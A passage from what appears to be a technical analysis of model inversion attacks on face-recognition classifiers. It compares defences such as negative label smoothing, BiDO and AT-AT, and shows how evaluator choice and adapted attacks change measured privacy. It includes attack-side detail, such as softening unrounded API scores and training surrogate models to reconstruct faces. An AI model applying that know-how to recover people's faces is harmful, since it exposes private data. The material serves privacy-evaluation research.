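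When applied to IF-GMI, which also adjusts the generator's internal values, the changes raised attack accuracy against negative label smoothing from 8.7% to 53.2% but reduced it against most other models, including the one trained with Mixup. That model was already more exposed to IF-GMI, which reached 76.1% without the changes. An evaluation that relied on standard PPA would have missed that exposure too.

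### A second evaluator

Attack accuracy also depends on the classifier used to score the reconstructions. In the first section, attack accuracy against a model trained to resist adversarial examples rose from 0.430 to 0.901 on the same images when the scoring classifier was trained similarly.

For the ordinary FaceScrub model, the same change of judge lowered the score from 0.823 to 0.463. The choice of judge can therefore change which model looks more private. With the usual judge, the ordinary model appears to leak about twice as much as the resistant one, but with the second judge the result is reversed. The usual judge classifies 96.9% of real test photographs correctly and the second 93.3%, so neither is obviously wrong.

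The adapted attack's success against negative label smoothing doesn't depend on this choice. With the second judge, its accuracy on FaceScrub rose from 6.9% to 47.6%.

### Privacy and adversarial robustness

Torp and colleagues propose a more general reason why some models leak less. A classifier can recognise people by features a person would also see, such as the shape of a nose, or by faint patterns that predict identity but disappear after a tiny change to the picture. A model that relies on the faint patterns is easy to fool with adversarial examples, but it should also be hard to invert, because a picture built from those patterns wouldn't look like anyone.

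To test this, they trained a model to rely on the faint patterns. Their method, AT-AT, makes tiny changes to each photograph and teaches the model to give the changed version a wrong name. This reduced attack accuracy from 84% to 6.5%. The adapted attack did not help against AT-AT on FaceScrub, where accuracy stayed at 5.8%, so the low figure here probably does reflect a change in what the model learned. However, AT-AT leaves the model highly vulnerable to tiny changes in its input. In Smith and colleagues' tests, changes of about an eighth of one brightness level per pixel were enough to make every prediction wrong.

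AT-AT doesn't always work. On another network trained on CelebA, Zhang and colleagues found that changes of that size again defeated every prediction, but attack accuracy fell only from 65% to 56%.

Torp and colleagues also fitted a formula that predicts attack accuracy from a model's accuracy on ordinary photographs and on slightly altered ones. For undefended models and three defences, including BiDO, its pseudo-R² was 0.95, where 1 would be a perfect fit. Smith and colleagues applied the same formula to 32 models trained in other ways, and the figure dropped to 0.32. They then refitted it on 16 models of the original kinds and tested it on the same 32:

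| Attack | Usual judge | Judge trained to resist adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| Standard PPA | 0.598 | 0.701 |
| Best of standard and adapted | 0.655 | 0.740 |

Adapting the attack and changing the judge both improved the predictions, which supports the idea that failed attacks had hidden part of the relationship. But the refit alone raised the figure from 0.32 to 0.598, a larger gain than the other two changes produced together. The formula also has five coefficients estimated from only 16 models. The evidence supports a link between robustness and leakage for face classifiers of this kind, but it doesn't establish precisely how much leakage changes with robustness.

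The link also suggests a different explanation for Zhang and colleagues' finding that Mixup loses far less robustness than AT-AT for each point by which it lowers attack accuracy. If much of the drop in attack accuracy comes from failed searches, Mixup may lose little robustness because it changes little about what the model reveals.

Failed attacks can make a model look more robust or more private than it is. Struppek and colleagues reported that negative label smoothing cut the success of one adversarial attack from 100% to 14%. Smith and colleagues ran a stronger set of attacks on a model trained the same way, with changes to the input of the same size, and its accuracy fell to zero.

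### What carries over to an API

An API customer can't choose the loss and step size of a gradient search on the provider's model. But the defences also affect attacks that use only scores or labels. Struppek and colleagues tested two such attacks on classifiers of 1,000 people from CelebA:

| Training | Classifier's accuracy | RLB-MI (scores) | BREP-MI (labels) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 85.7% | 52% | 49.0% |
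| Negative label smoothing | 80.0% | 19% | 48.7% |
| BiDO, weaker setting | 79.1% | 35% | 42.6% |
| BiDO, stronger setting | 70.2% | 25% | 27.1% |

Negative label smoothing greatly weakened the score attack but had almost no effect on BREP-MI, the label attack, which searches for the boundary between classes and does not use confidence scores. The defence would therefore give an API that returned only labels almost no protection against BREP-MI. BiDO weakened both attacks, but its stronger setting also lowered the classifier's accuracy by more than 15 points.

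Even the 19% may be too optimistic, because RLB-MI wasn't adapted either. An attacker who receives the full, unrounded scores can soften them without the provider's help. In the toy example, the scores for logits (10, 5, 0) are 0.9933, 0.0067 and 0.00005. Taking their logarithms, dividing by 5 and applying softmax again gives back 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. RLB-MI could then compute its reward from the softened scores, though neither of the 2026 papers tested this.

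Rounding would make that much harder. To two decimals, the same scores are 0.99, 0.01 and 0.00, so an attacker can't recover the third class's logit from them. Overconfident training may therefore give more protection to an API that rounds its scores than to one that returns them in full. But an attacker could still train a surrogate on the API's answers, as SMILE and LOKT do, and run the adapted search on the surrogate's gradients.

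Every customer who relies on a confidence threshold receives the same inflated scores for strangers, and therefore all the same false matches, whether or not anyone attacks the model.
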